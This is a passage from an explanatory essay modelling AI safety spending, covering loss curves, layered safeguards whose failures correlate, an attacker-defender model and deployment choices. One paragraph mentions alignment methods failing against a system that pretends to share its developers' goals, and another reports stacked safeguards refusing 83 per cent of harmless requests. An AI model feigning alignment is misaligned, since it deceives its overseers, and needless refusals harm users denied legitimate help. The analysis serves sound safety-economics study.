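On the exponential curve, each unit of spending removes about 1 per cent of the remaining loss. The developer should keep spending until another unit prevents only one unit of loss, which happens when the remaining loss is 100. Each tenfold increase in the stakes adds 230 units to the spending needed to reach that point, but the remaining loss is still 100. On the 1/s curve, the remaining loss equals the spending at the best level of defence, so both grow tenfold when the stakes grow a hundredfold.

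The two budgets nearly match at the lower stakes, so a developer could not tell from its current budget which curve it was on. Its record of failures would be more informative, since the residual losses already differ by a factor of ten.

At the higher stakes, assuming the wrong curve is costly, and wrongly assuming the exponential curve costs more than wrongly assuming 1/s. A developer that assumes the exponential curve when the true curve is 1/s spends 1,382 and faces an expected loss of about 72,000. It could have kept the total of spending and expected loss to 20,000, so the mistake wastes about 54,000. A developer that makes the opposite mistake spends 10,000 when the total could have been about 1,500, which wastes about 8,500.

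The residual loss also stops being constant if even one failure in 100,000 would happen regardless of spending. In that case, the best budgets on the exponential curve do not change, but the residual loss rises from 110 to 1,100 as the stakes grow.

### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Losses from separate threats don't simply add up when the harm is a catastrophe that nobody recovers from. Gordon and Loeb illustrate the problem in a footnote with two independent threats, which arise with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Each threat that arises has a 0.1 chance of succeeding, and a second breach adds no further loss. Adding the two risks gives 0.17, but the chance of at least one breach is 0.1628.

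The gap is small with two threats but grows very large with thousands of uses. If each use independently has a small chance p of causing the catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it over N uses is very close to exp(−Np). If the catastrophe causes a loss of K, the expected loss is about K·(1 − exp(−Np)). The marginal value of lowering p is then about K·N·exp(−Np), compared with K·N in the basic formula.

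The table sets p at 0.001 and gives this marginal value in units of K. The last two columns show what would happen if the developer could make each use a hundred times safer.

| Uses | Chance of survival | Marginal value of lowering p | Chance of survival if p is 0.00001 | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90 | 99.9% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 368 | 99.0% | 62.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.45 | 90.5% | 90.5 |

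At first, a small improvement in safety becomes more valuable as the system is used more, because there are more occasions when it might avert the catastrophe. Beyond 1,000 uses, its value falls. At 10,000 uses, the catastrophe is almost certain even with a slightly safer system.

A small safety improvement is worth about 200 times less at 10,000 uses than at 100, but the hundredfold improvement in the last column is worth nearly ten times more. The low marginal value at 10,000 uses therefore doesn't mean that safety work is pointless there.

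When safety has a price, the first-order condition can fail to identify the best budget. Let the catastrophe cost 10,000, let there be 10,000 uses, and let spending s reduce p to 0.001·exp(−0.01s). The first unit of spending saves less than 0.05, so a developer that added one unit at a time only if it paid for itself would spend nothing and face an expected loss of almost 10,000. The saving per unit grows as spending rises, reaching 1 at a budget of about 43.5. The first-order condition holds there, but total cost peaks at about 10,028. The condition holds again at the best budget, about 690, where the total cost is only 790.

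When returns increase before they diminish, the first-order condition can hold at the worst budget. The implicit-function formula still produces an answer there, but it can have the wrong sign. Sarver gives the same warning for profit maximisation, where a point that meets the first-order condition may not be a maximum.

These figures also assume that the uses fail independently. If they all fail together, as in the earlier leaked-file example, the value of a safer system does not depend on N.

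### Results without smooth curves

Many safety decisions are choices among a few large projects, so the developer can't adjust its spending one unit at a time. Suppose each failure costs 10 and the developer can retrain its model partly, fully or not at all.

| Option | Cost | Failure probability | Total cost at 1,000 uses | Total cost at 2,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 1% | 100 | 200 |
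| Partial retraining | 40 | 0.9% | 130 | 220 |
| Full retraining | 100 | 0.1% | 110 | 120 |

The best spending jumps from 0 to 100 at about 1,111 uses, and partial retraining is never the best choice. A derivative cannot describe this jump, but the best spending still cannot fall as the number of uses rises. If full retraining were worth its cost at 1,000 uses, it would also be worth it at 2,000, because it would prevent twice the loss for the same price.

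This argument is a simple case of monotone comparative statics, methods for finding the direction of a change without calculus. Topkis's 1978 theorem requires only increasing differences, which here means that any step up in spending saves at least as much when the parameter is higher. The best choice then never falls as the parameter rises. If several budgets tie for best, neither the lowest nor the highest of them falls. The theorem allows curves with jumps or increasing returns and best choices at the edge of the range, so it does not guarantee that the best choice rises.

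Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choice not to fall as a parameter rises. For a single choice, such as a safety budget, the condition is called single crossing. If a higher budget is at least as good as a lower one, it must remain so when the parameter rises, and if it is strictly better, it must remain strictly better, though its advantage may shrink. Sarver explains that the condition is necessary in the sense that, without it, the best choice falls for some pair of options.

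Safety spending is simply added to the other terms in the developer's total cost. Sarver shows that for objectives of this kind, increasing differences, and not just the weaker condition, is necessary if the result must hold at every price and for every set of options. To claim that more capable systems never call for less safety spending, whatever safety work costs, a modeller therefore has to show that every increase in spending saves at least as much for a more capable system.

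The eroding defence fails this test. Raising spending by 7, from 9 to 16, saves about 4 when e is 1, about 13 when e is 25 and less than 6 when e is 100, so the increase is worthwhile only at intermediate values of e.

The single catastrophe also fails this condition when the parameter is deployment. Suppose the catastrophe costs 10,000 and the only safety project available costs 5,000 and makes each use a hundred times safer, as in the survival table. The project reduces the expected loss by 942 at 100 uses, 9,048 at 10,000 uses and 67 at 500,000 uses, so the developer should buy it only at 10,000 uses. The reduction is small at 500,000 uses because the chance of catastrophe is above 99 per cent even with the project. The rule that more deployment calls for more one-off safety spending therefore depends on losses that keep adding up.

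A related rule holds even here when the parameter is the share of the loss that the developer bears. The larger that share, the more the developer saves from each increase in safety, whatever the shape of the curve and whether the harm can happen once or many times. So, given the same deployment and options, a firm that pays for 1 per cent of the harm never has reason to spend more on safety than a planner who counts all of it.

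These results do not determine how much the budget rises. The 1/s and exponential curves both have increasing differences in the stakes, yet the same hundredfold rise in stakes adds 9,000 to the budget under the 1/s curve and 461 under the exponential curve. Even without knowing the curve, we can set a rough limit. The increase in spending cannot exceed the expected loss that the old budget would leave at the new level of deployment, because otherwise keeping the old budget would be better. In the example where use grew from 1,000 to 100,000, that limit is 10,000 and the actual increase was 900. Strulovici and Weber's method also gives bounds on how strongly the best choice responds to a parameter.

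When a developer chooses several measures at once, the analysis needs a further condition, because more of one measure may reduce the need for another. Shannon and Milgrom's theorem requires quasisupermodularity, which roughly means that a worthwhile increase in one measure remains worthwhile when another is raised. In *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, Amir and Rietzke (2025) show that neither objective has to meet this condition when only two cases are compared, such as a firm and a planner. They construct a third problem that meets the condition and lies between the other two, then compare each original problem with it.

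## Choosing between several safety measures

Besides a one-off measure such as safety training, a developer can pay for a per-use measure, such as checking each output. Let t be spending on training and m be spending on checking each use (m no longer stands for marginal effectiveness). If the failure probability is 1/(tm), the developer minimises

t + Nm + NL/(tm)

Raising t by 1 per cent lowers the expected loss by about 1 per cent, and so does raising m by 1 per cent. The developer should therefore increase each measure until 1 per cent of its bill equals 1 per cent of the residual loss. At that point the training bill t, the checking bill Nm and the residual loss are all equal, which gives

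t = (N²L)^(1/3) and m = (L/N)^(1/3)

The table uses a loss of 1,000 per failure.

| Uses | Training | Checking per use | Total checking | Failure probability | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

When use grows a thousandfold, the developer spends a hundred times as much on training and checks each use a tenth as carefully. Each measure still gets half the budget, because the total checking bill also grows a hundredfold. With one use, a thousandfold rise in the loss per failure raises both training (t) and checking (m) tenfold. The developer therefore does more of both when a system is more harmful, but trains more and checks each use less when it is more widely used.

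Now suppose the two measures follow exponential curves, so the failure probability is exp(−0.01t − m), where t is spending on training and m is spending on checking each use. The developer can cut this probability by about 63 per cent by spending either another 100 on training or another 1 on checking each use, which costs N in total for N uses. Checking is cheaper below 100 uses and training is cheaper above 100, so there is no reason to combine them.

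| Uses | Training | Checking per use | Total spending | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 6.9 | 684 | 99 |
| 101 | 692 | 0 | 692 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 921 | 0 | 921 | 100 |

Between 99 and 101 uses, the total budget barely changes, but all of it moves from checking to training.

Both results come from the choice of formula, not from evidence about AI. In both formulas, spending has diminishing returns and the two measures work as independent layers. The equal split comes from giving t and m the same exponent. If the failure probability were 1/(t^a·m^b), training would get a/(a + b) of the budget at every level of use. A paper's recommendation to fund both measures, or only one, may therefore result from the formula it assumed.

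A developer could test which formula is more accurate by doubling the amount of checking. This would halve the number of failures under the first formula, whereas under the second, doubling m from 3 to 6 would remove 95 per cent of them.

### Substitutes and complements

Training and checking are substitutes in both formulas. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of the failures that remain after training. If 100 failures remain, it catches 90. If better training leaves only 10, it catches 9 at the same cost.

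This is why wider use led to lighter checks in the first table. For a given amount of training, the best spending on each check is √(L/t), which does not depend on N because each use has its own check. Wider use justifies more training, and better training makes careful checks less worthwhile. Cheaper training has a similar effect. With one use, cutting the price of training to an eighth raises the best t from 10 to 40 and lowers the best m from 10 to 5.

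Measures can be complements when an attacker chooses where to strike. Suppose a thief can copy an AI model by either breaking into the developer's servers or bribing an employee, and picks whichever is more likely to work. If the developer spends s on protecting a route and the thief's chance of success by that route is 1/s, the overall chance of theft depends only on the less protected route. Extra spending on the other route achieves nothing, so the developer should spend equally on both.

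With stakes of 10,000, the best spending is about 71 on each route, and the total cost, including the residual loss, is 283. With only one route, the total cost would be 200. If the price of protecting the servers fell to an eighth, the best level of protection would rise from 71 to 94 on both routes. Cheaper server security therefore makes it worth spending more to prevent bribery, whereas cheaper training made it worth spending less on checks.

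Two measures can also be neither substitutes nor complements. If accidents happen separately on two routes and their losses add up, protecting one route does not change the value of protecting the other. Before deciding how the measures interact, a modeller therefore needs to know whether an opponent chooses the route.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The thief's choice is a weakest-link problem, in which the lowest level of protection determines the result. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) contrasted this rule with two others, in which the result depends on the sum of all contributions or on the largest one. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with city walls. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total effort. If the wall varies in height, the lowest point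 matters most, and if there are several walls, only the highest one may matter.

Under total effort, a single developer that pays for everything should buy whichever measure adds a unit of protection most cheaply. Under best shot, it should put all its money into one measure. Under weakest link, it should raise every measure to the same level.

The problem is harder when different organisations pay for the measures. Suppose a failure costs the developer 10,000 and its customer 2,500, and the failure probability is 1 divided by the combined level of protection. Acting alone, the developer would spend 100 and the customer 50.

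Under total effort, the developer spends 100 and the customer spends nothing, because the developer already provides more protection than the customer would have bought. A total of 112 would be best for the two together. Under weakest link, neither gains by exceeding the other's level, so both spend at most 50, although 79 each would be best for the two together. The party with less to lose sets the level of safety. Both could also end up at a lower level, since neither would gain by raising its protection alone. Varian considers the highest of these outcomes the most likely because both parties prefer it.

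Varian shows that if contributors' costs vary, adding contributors helps under total effort because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can provide safety cheaply. It hurts under weakest link because a larger group is also more likely to include someone for whom safety is very expensive.

The best law also depends on which rule applies. Under total effort, a court can get the best result by making the party that can prevent failures most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. This generally does not work under weakest link, where the court must instead set a standard of care and penalise whoever falls below it.

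These predictions have some experimental support. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute in sequence and found the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

Free riding can even make backup measures harmful. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, considers organisations that assign two or more people to a task that any one of them could do. Each person may take less care because the others are there, so the system can become less reliable. A human reviewer who knows that an automated check comes next might also take less care. A model of both layers would then underestimate the reviewer's failure rate if it used the rate for a reviewer working alone.

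### Layers that fail together

AI developers combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth, because each one has limitations, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the evidence. If two safeguards each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together only 0.01 per cent of the time.

A shared cause of failure can ruin this calculation. Suppose both layers rely on the same list of forbidden topics, and 0.5 per cent of harmful requests concern a topic that is missing from the list. Both layers miss all of these requests, and each independently misses 1 per cent of the rest. The chance that both fail is then

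0.5% + 99.5% × 0.01% ≈ 0.51%

which is about 50 times higher than before. (If the 1 per cent already includes the missing topics, the answer is 0.50 per cent.)

The shared cause also changes which extra layer is worth buying. If the stakes are 100,000, the two layers leave an expected loss of about 510. A third layer that uses the same list, and misses only 1 per cent of the other requests, would save about 10. A third layer that works independently of the first two would save about 459, even if it missed 10 per cent of requests, because it would catch most of the requests on topics missing from the list.

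Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about methods for getting AI systems to behave as intended. When ten methods each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10 per cent if the methods always fail together. They say researchers should often favour methods that fail for unusual reasons, even if those methods fail more often.

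Dung and Mai also compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a system that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three methods that are cheap to add to current systems shared almost all the same weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. The methods with fewer weaknesses were more expensive. One of them, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

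If this pattern is right, a developer that chooses layers by price will tend to buy layers that fail together. The comparison rests on the two researchers' judgement, and they describe it as exploratory. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail for different reasons.

Measurements of real safeguards are scarce. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact chance that two layers both fail on the same input. If their failure probabilities are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their failures is ρ, it is

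p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail together about 0.51 per cent of the time. Adding the second layer therefore roughly halves the risk, instead of cutting it a hundredfold as it would if the failures were independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older AI models whose trained parameters are public. The safeguards did not fail independently. Much of the overlap seemed to arise because some harmful requests were harder to block whichever safeguard was in use, so even very different mechanisms can fail for the same reason. Where the data were precise enough for a comparison, the full set failed more often than estimates based on the safeguards' separate failure rates. In one test, the full set also refused 83 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with the 60 per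 cent implied by the separate results. A model that counts only the price of each safeguard leaves out the burden these refusals place on users.

Engineers who lack such measurements often assume that some fraction of each layer's failures has a shared cause. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for protecting government chatbots, puts this fraction at 15 per cent or less. Two layers that each fail 1 per cent of the time would then fail together at most 0.16 per cent of the time. The 15 per cent comes from a classification of attack types, not from observed failures, so trying several values is better.

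### Preventing harm or limiting it

A developer can also reduce the harm that a failure does. It might keep backups, restrict what the AI system can change, or prepare to shut it down quickly. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, used "self-protection" for spending that lowers the probability of a loss and "self-insurance" for spending that lowers its size. Later economists applied the distinction more widely, including to national security (Ihori and McGuire, 2008, *National Adversity*).

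In the cost formula, prevention lowers p and damage limitation lowers L. Because the expected loss is p times L, the two measures are usually substitutes. If the stakes are 10,000 and p = 1/s, the developer spends 100 on prevention and has a residual loss of 100. A backup system that reduces the loss from each failure by three-quarters would lower the stakes to 2,500. The best spending on prevention and the residual loss would then each fall to 50. This saves the developer 100 in total, so the backup system is worth buying at any price below 100.

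A developer that buys the backup system and cuts prevention to 50 makes failures twice as likely. This is acceptable if the backup works, but dangerous if the developer has overestimated it. If the backup is useless, the developer's expected loss is 200, compared with 100 if it had never bought the system.

Damage limitation can work whatever caused the failure. In the example with the incomplete list of topics, a third layer that used the same list barely reduced the expected loss. A measure that halved the harm from each failure would cut the expected loss of 510 by about 255, even though it would not find the missing topics.

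Damage limitation is less useful when nothing can replace what is lost. Cook and Graham point out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that markets can value, and that irreplaceable goods need a separate theory. A backup can restore a deleted database, but there may be no comparable remedy for a lost life or a catastrophe that nobody recovers from.

### A race between attacker and defender

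In the models so far, the chance of failure depends only on what the developer spends. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let an attacker respond. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other sees that choice before making its own. The developer can pay for testing, which prevents break-ins, or for faster repair, which limits the damage from them.

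The developer and the attacker are both looking for the same weakness in an AI system. The developer's testing finds it at a rate D, so the average wait would be 1/D if nobody else were looking. The attacker chooses an amount of effort, a, and finds the weakness at a rate of r for each unit of effort. The attacker gets there first with probability

ra/(ra + D)

After a break-in, the developer repairs the system at rate R, so the attacker can use the weakness for an average time of 1/R. The attacker gains v per unit of time and pays c in advance per unit of effort.

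A small amount of effort, a, wins the race with a probability of about ra/D. The prize is worth v/R on average, so the expected gain is about vra/(DR), while the cost is ca. Searching is not worthwhile if

D·R ≥ vr/c

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, T. (Majumdar and Chavan write m and μ for the two rates and θ for the threshold; their θ is unrelated to capability.) The product appears because the attacker cares about the chance of winning, which testing reduces, multiplied by the value of winning, which repair reduces.

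The table uses the figures from their numerical examples, with a threshold of 4, starting rates of 1, and a loss of 8 to the developer for each unit of time the attacker has access.

| Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of a break-in | Average time with access | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
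| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the rate of testing or the rate of repair reduces the chance of a break-in by the same amount, because only the product of the two rates matters to the attacker. Faster repair reduces the loss more than more frequent testing does, because it also shortens the break-ins that still happen. While attacks continue, the two measures are substitutes, since faster repair leaves less harm for testing to prevent.

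More testing can make the attacker try harder. With a repair rate of 1, raising the discovery rate from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's optimal effort from 0.75 to 1, because the attacker has to search faster to compete. The chance of a break-in still falls, from 75 to 50 per cent. A rise in attempted attacks therefore does not mean that the extra testing has failed.

### When full deterrence is not worth buying

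The cheapest way to reach the threshold depends on the price of each measure. If a one-unit increase in either rate costs 1, raising both from 1 to 2 costs 2, while raising only one from 1 to 4 costs 3. If one measure is much more expensive, the developer should leave it at its starting level and raise the other.

Even the cheapest way to achieve full deterrence may cost too much. Suppose repair is too expensive to speed up and each extra unit of discovery costs 1.2. Raising the discovery rate from 1 to 4 costs 3.6 and removes the whole expected loss of 4. Stopping at a rate of about 2.8 has a lower total cost of 3.47, because the developer spends 2.13 and has an expected loss of 1.33. Going from there to full deterrence would cost another 1.47 to save 1.33.

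Majumdar and Chavan computed the best policy for 25,921 combinations of prices, with each measure's price ranging from 0.125 to 16. The results fall into five regimes, three of which share the last row of this table.

| Price of one more unit | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Discovery costs 1 or less, or repair costs 0.25 or less | Deter the attacker completely |
| Discovery costs at least 2 and repair costs at least 6 | Buy nothing extra |
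| Any other combination | Buy more discovery, more repair or both, while some attacks continue |

The limits for repair are further apart because the value of an extra unit falls quickly as the developer adds more. The first extra unit is worth up to 6, because break-ins are still long. If the developer relies on repair alone to deter the attacker, the last unit is worth 0.25, because by then the few remaining break-ins are very short.

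Attacks can continue even when the developer buys both measures. When discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the best policy raises both rates, but a third of the races still end in a break-in. If repair becomes cheaper, the developer buys more repair and less discovery. As long as it still buys some of each and attacks continue, break-ins become shorter but remain just as common.

Majumdar and Chavan also vary the attacker's costs, holding the price of discovery at 0.6 and that of repair at 1.2. When attacking costs 4 or more per unit of effort, the starting defences are enough. Between 0.6 and 4, the developer buys exactly enough to deter the attacker. At 0.25 it buys both measures but accepts some attacks, and at 0.125 it buys only repair, which lowers its total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. If AI makes attacks cheaper, the best defence may therefore shift from keeping attackers out to removing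 them quickly.

Greater capability has two opposing effects on whether deterrence is worthwhile. If the repair rate is fixed and the initial defences do not already deter the attacker, full deterrence is best when an extra unit of discovery costs at most Hc/(2vr), where H is the developer's loss per unit of time. A more capable system may do more harm in an attacker's hands, which raises H and favours deterrence. It may also be worth more to the attacker, which raises v and makes deterrence less worthwhile. If H and v both double, this cost limit stays the same, but the developer needs twice the discovery rate to deter the attacker.

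The 25,921 results solve the same equations at different prices, so their number does not make the model more realistic. Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameter values as illustrative. They also checked their formulas against a general-purpose optimiser in 300 random cases and simulated the race, but these checks test the algebra, not the assumptions about attackers.

The most questionable assumption is that both the attacker's gain and the developer's loss grow with the length of the break-in. This fits an attacker who misuses a system for as long as the access lasts, but not a thief who copies a model in an hour and keeps the copy. Repairing the system after the theft would neither deter the thief nor reduce the loss, so the developer would have to rely on prevention. There is also no one to deter when failures are accidents.

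According to the same paper, repeated testing and repair can eventually remove every weakness if the number of possible attacks is finite, testing always has some minimum chance of finding each one, and repairs work and last. With 1,000 possible attacks and at least a 1 per cent chance of finding each one per round, about 1,150 rounds are enough for 99 per cent confidence that none remain. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 70 rounds.

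Repairs that stop whole families of attacks are far more effective than repairs that stop one attack at a time. If each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random, fixing them all individually takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to ten equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, the average falls to about 29 rounds.

New capabilities can undermine this guarantee. For example, a system that accepts longer inputs may be open to attacks that were impossible before. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, some may always remain, even though testing can eventually find any particular one. Majumdar and Chavan also note that later updates can undo earlier repairs, so a developer has to keep testing for weaknesses it has already fixed.

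### Matching protection to the stakes

A developer must also decide which uses to protect most. Suppose there are 100 uses, one with stakes of 10,000 and 99 with stakes of 1 each, and the failure probability for each use is 1 divided by the amount the developer spends protecting it.

| | Spending on the important use | Spending on each other use | Total spending | Residual loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
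| Targeted | 100 | 1 | 199 | 199 | 398 |
| Uniform | 10 | 10 | 1,005 | 1,005 | 2,010 |

Uniform protection costs about five times as much overall and leaves the important use ten times as likely to fail. (The formula requires spending of at least 1 on each use. If the developer could leave the minor uses unprotected and simply accept a loss of 1 on each, targeting would cost only 299.)

In general, the total cost under targeted protection is twice the sum of the square roots of the stakes. Under uniform protection, it is twice the square root of the product of the number of uses and the total stakes. The two costs are equal only when every use has the same stakes, and the advantage of targeting grows as the stakes become more unequal.

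Targeting depends on recognising the important use. A developer that mistakes it for a minor use spends only 1 on protecting it and loses 10,000. Targeting still costs less on average than uniform protection if the chance of this mistake is below about 16 per cent. The developer can also allow for mistakes by giving every use some extra protection. If the chance of missing the important use is 5 per cent, raising spending on each apparently minor use from 1 to about 2.5 lowers the expected total cost from 888 to 677.

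An online essay, *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, uses this kind of reasoning to defend very expensive safety measures. It argues that the common objection to them, that a developer that pays for them will lose business to one that does not, assumes the developer applies them to everything. If a measure makes an action cost 100 times as much but only 0.1 per cent of actions need it, the total cost rises by about 10 per cent.

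According to the essay, some of those actions are fairly obvious, such as developing new frontier AI models or moving a large company's main database. The essay also suggests that organisations can redesign their work so that the dangerous steps are few and separate, as companies do when they let only a handful of employees use the bank account.

The result is sensitive to the fraction of actions that need protection. The total cost almost doubles if that fraction is 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. The author acknowledges that risk might be spread across too many tasks for this approach to work, but does not expect this. A reader objected that the "top" fraction of tasks could mean either the most dangerous requests or the most capable models, and that developers already run safety classifiers on every request. The author replied that it means the tasks where reliability matters most,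 such as work on a critical database, and that existing classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous requests.

The weakest-link problem is more serious. If an attacker can cause the same harm through a task the developer considers routine, protecting the obviously critical tasks only shifts the attack to the routine one. Targeting critical tasks works best when the harm can be caused only through them, or when the developer has restricted what routine tasks can reach.

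Targeting also affects the choice between training and checking. Every use shares the same training, but a developer can check some uses more carefully than others. Suppose each of the same 100 uses has a failure probability of 1/(tm), as at the start of this section. If the developer must check every use equally, it should spend about 100 on training and 100 on checking, for a total cost of 301. If it can target its checks, it should spend about 34 on training and 34 on checking, for a total cost of 102. It then spends 17 on checking the important use and 0.17 on checking each minor use.

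## Letting the developer decide how widely to deploy

So far, the developer has chosen how to protect its system and has taken deployment, N, as given. If it can also choose N, it has a second way to limit harm, by deploying the system less widely. It also has a second way to respond when the system becomes safer, by deploying it more widely.

Choi solves this joint problem for a firm, such as a hospital or a bank, that deploys an AI system it did not build. The harm is a security breach. A laboratory deciding how widely to release its own model faces a similar choice if it bears the losses itself.

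### The firm's problem

The firm chooses deployment N, meaning how broadly it integrates AI across the organisation, and security spending s. It maximises

(θ + μ)·N − N²/2 − [N/(N + s)]·κNθ − s

(Choi writes α, d and λ for N, s and κ.) Each unit of deployment produces θ, the capability of the AI system, plus μ, the extra value from well-organised workflows and trained staff. The term N²/2 is the cost of reorganising the firm around AI, which rises faster than deployment. The next term is the expected loss from a breach, which is the probability of a breach, given by the contest form, times the damage, κNθ. If breaches were impossible, the firm would deploy θ + μ.

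The damage includes θ because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more authority. The firm's controls, such as limits on permissions and barriers between datasets, determine κ, the severity of losses. These controls take years to build, so the firm takes κ as given. It can adjust s, its spending on monitoring and incident response, much faster.

For a given level of deployment N, the best security spending is N·(√(κθ) − 1), as found earlier. Defence per unit of deployment is therefore √(κθ) − 1, and the breach probability is 1/√(κθ). If κθ is 1 or less, the firm buys no defence.

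Each unit of deployment then costs √(κθ) − 1 in defence and a further √(κθ) in expected losses. Subtracting both from the value of deployment leaves a profit of

(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(κθ))·N − N²/2

which is highest when

N\* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(κθ)

A firm that buys no defence should instead deploy μ + θ(1 − κ). Choi requires κ below μ + 1, because a firm with higher losses might do best to use no AI.

### When better AI reduces deployment

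For a firm that buys defence, one more unit of capability adds 1 to the value of each unit of deployment and √(κ/θ) to its security cost. When θ is below κ, the cost grows faster than the value, so the firm deploys a better system less widely. A firm that buys no defence does the same if κ is above 1. So if κ is above 1, deployment falls until θ reaches κ and then rises, and if κ is 1 or less, deployment never falls. Choi calls the fall the deployment paradox.

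The result depends on γ, the percentage by which authority grows when capability rises by 1 per cent. The table varies γ and holds κ and μ at 2. Its figures are calculated from the formula in Choi's appendix.

| γ | Deployment at θ = 1 | At θ = 2 | At θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 2.17 | 4.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.64 | 3.00 |
| 1 (Choi's main case) | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |

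When γ is zero, the firm gives a better system no more authority than the old one had, and the paradox disappears. When γ is 2, the firm stops using AI altogether before θ reaches 2. Choi reports that no dataset records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* makes the same assumption. It argues that AI agents need broad access to data and systems to work well, and that a compromised agent is hard to distinguish from one working normally. It predicts that firms will confine agents to sandboxes, or closed test environments, until someone solves this problem. This prediction is an opinion and isn't backed by a measurement of γ.

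### Keeping the older system

A firm can also refuse the better system. At the profit-maximizing level of deployment, N\*, profit is N\*²/2, so the system that the firm would deploy more widely is also more profitable.

Choi compares an older system with θ = 0.5 and a new one with θ = 2, again with μ = 2. A financial firm with κ = 1.25 would deploy 1.88 of the old system or 1.84 of the new one, so it keeps the old one. Improvements raise the firm's profit once θ passes the turning point of 1.25, but at θ = 2 they have not yet made up for the earlier fall. The firm would switch once the new system's θ reached about 2.17. A healthcare firm with κ = 2 would wait until θ reached 4.5, nine times the capability of the old system.

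Better controls can change this decision as well. The financial firm would accept the new system at θ = 2 if it lowered κ from 1.25 to just under 1.20. (Rivals that adopt the new system might also force its hand, but here the firm has no rivals.)

In an extension, Choi supposes that lowering κ by an amount I costs kI²/2, and shows that a firm leaves some of the weakness in its controls if k is high enough. If we work through the healthcare case, with κ = 2 and θ = μ = 2, the firm lowers κ only to about 1.6 when k is 4, but all the way to zero when k is 3.5. Lower κ leads to wider deployment, which makes further reductions in κ more valuable, so a small subsidy could have a large effect. No real firm could bring κ to zero, but the same feedback would operate over a smaller range.

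### Total defence and expected losses

To compare industries, Choi sets κ proportional to IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach, scaled so that the average across all industries is 1. The table uses θ = μ = 2, so every firm would deploy 4.00 if breaches were impossible. The columns for defence per unit and expected loss are further calculations from the model.

| Industry | κ | Deployment | Defence per unit | Total defence | Breach probability | Expected loss |
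|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.62 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 84% | 3.1 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.98 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 66% | 3.0 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.84 | 0.58 | 1.07 | 63% | 2.9 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 2.0 |

(Choi prints 1.00 for total defence in the industrial row, but the formula gives 1.01.) The breach probabilities look high because they refer only to the added exposure from AI. An 84 per cent probability means the retailer leaves 84 per cent of that exposure undefended, not that it expects a company-wide breach.

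Healthcare spends less on defence in total than financial services, although its losses are 60 per cent more severe. It spends much more per unit but deploys just over half as much. With θ = μ = 2, total defence peaks when κ is about 1.53, and above that, more severe losses reduce the budget. An observer should therefore judge how careful a firm is by its security budget per unit of deployment.

Expected losses are higher in retail than in healthcare, even though healthcare breaches are more severe. To see why, suppose the healthcare firm improves its controls until its κ matches the retailer's.

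| | Deployment | Total defence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| κ falls to 0.71 and the firm changes nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The firm also reduces its defence | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| The firm also deploys more | 2.62 | 0.50 | 3.12 |

The better controls would cut the expected loss by about 65 per cent if the firm kept its deployment unchanged. Instead, the firm deploys more widely, which raises the expected loss above its original level. The firm is still acting in its own interest, because its profit rises from 0.5 to 3.4.

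The pattern holds only over part of the range. With these values, the expected loss is highest when κ is about 0.78. Below that point, further improvements in the controls reduce the loss, and at κ = 0.25 it falls to 1.75.

### Care and activity

The last two rows of that table show the firm taking less care with each unit of deployment and also deploying more units. The distinction between care and activity comes from Shavell's (1980) paper on accident law, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. A driver's speed is a matter of care, and the number of trips is a matter of activity.

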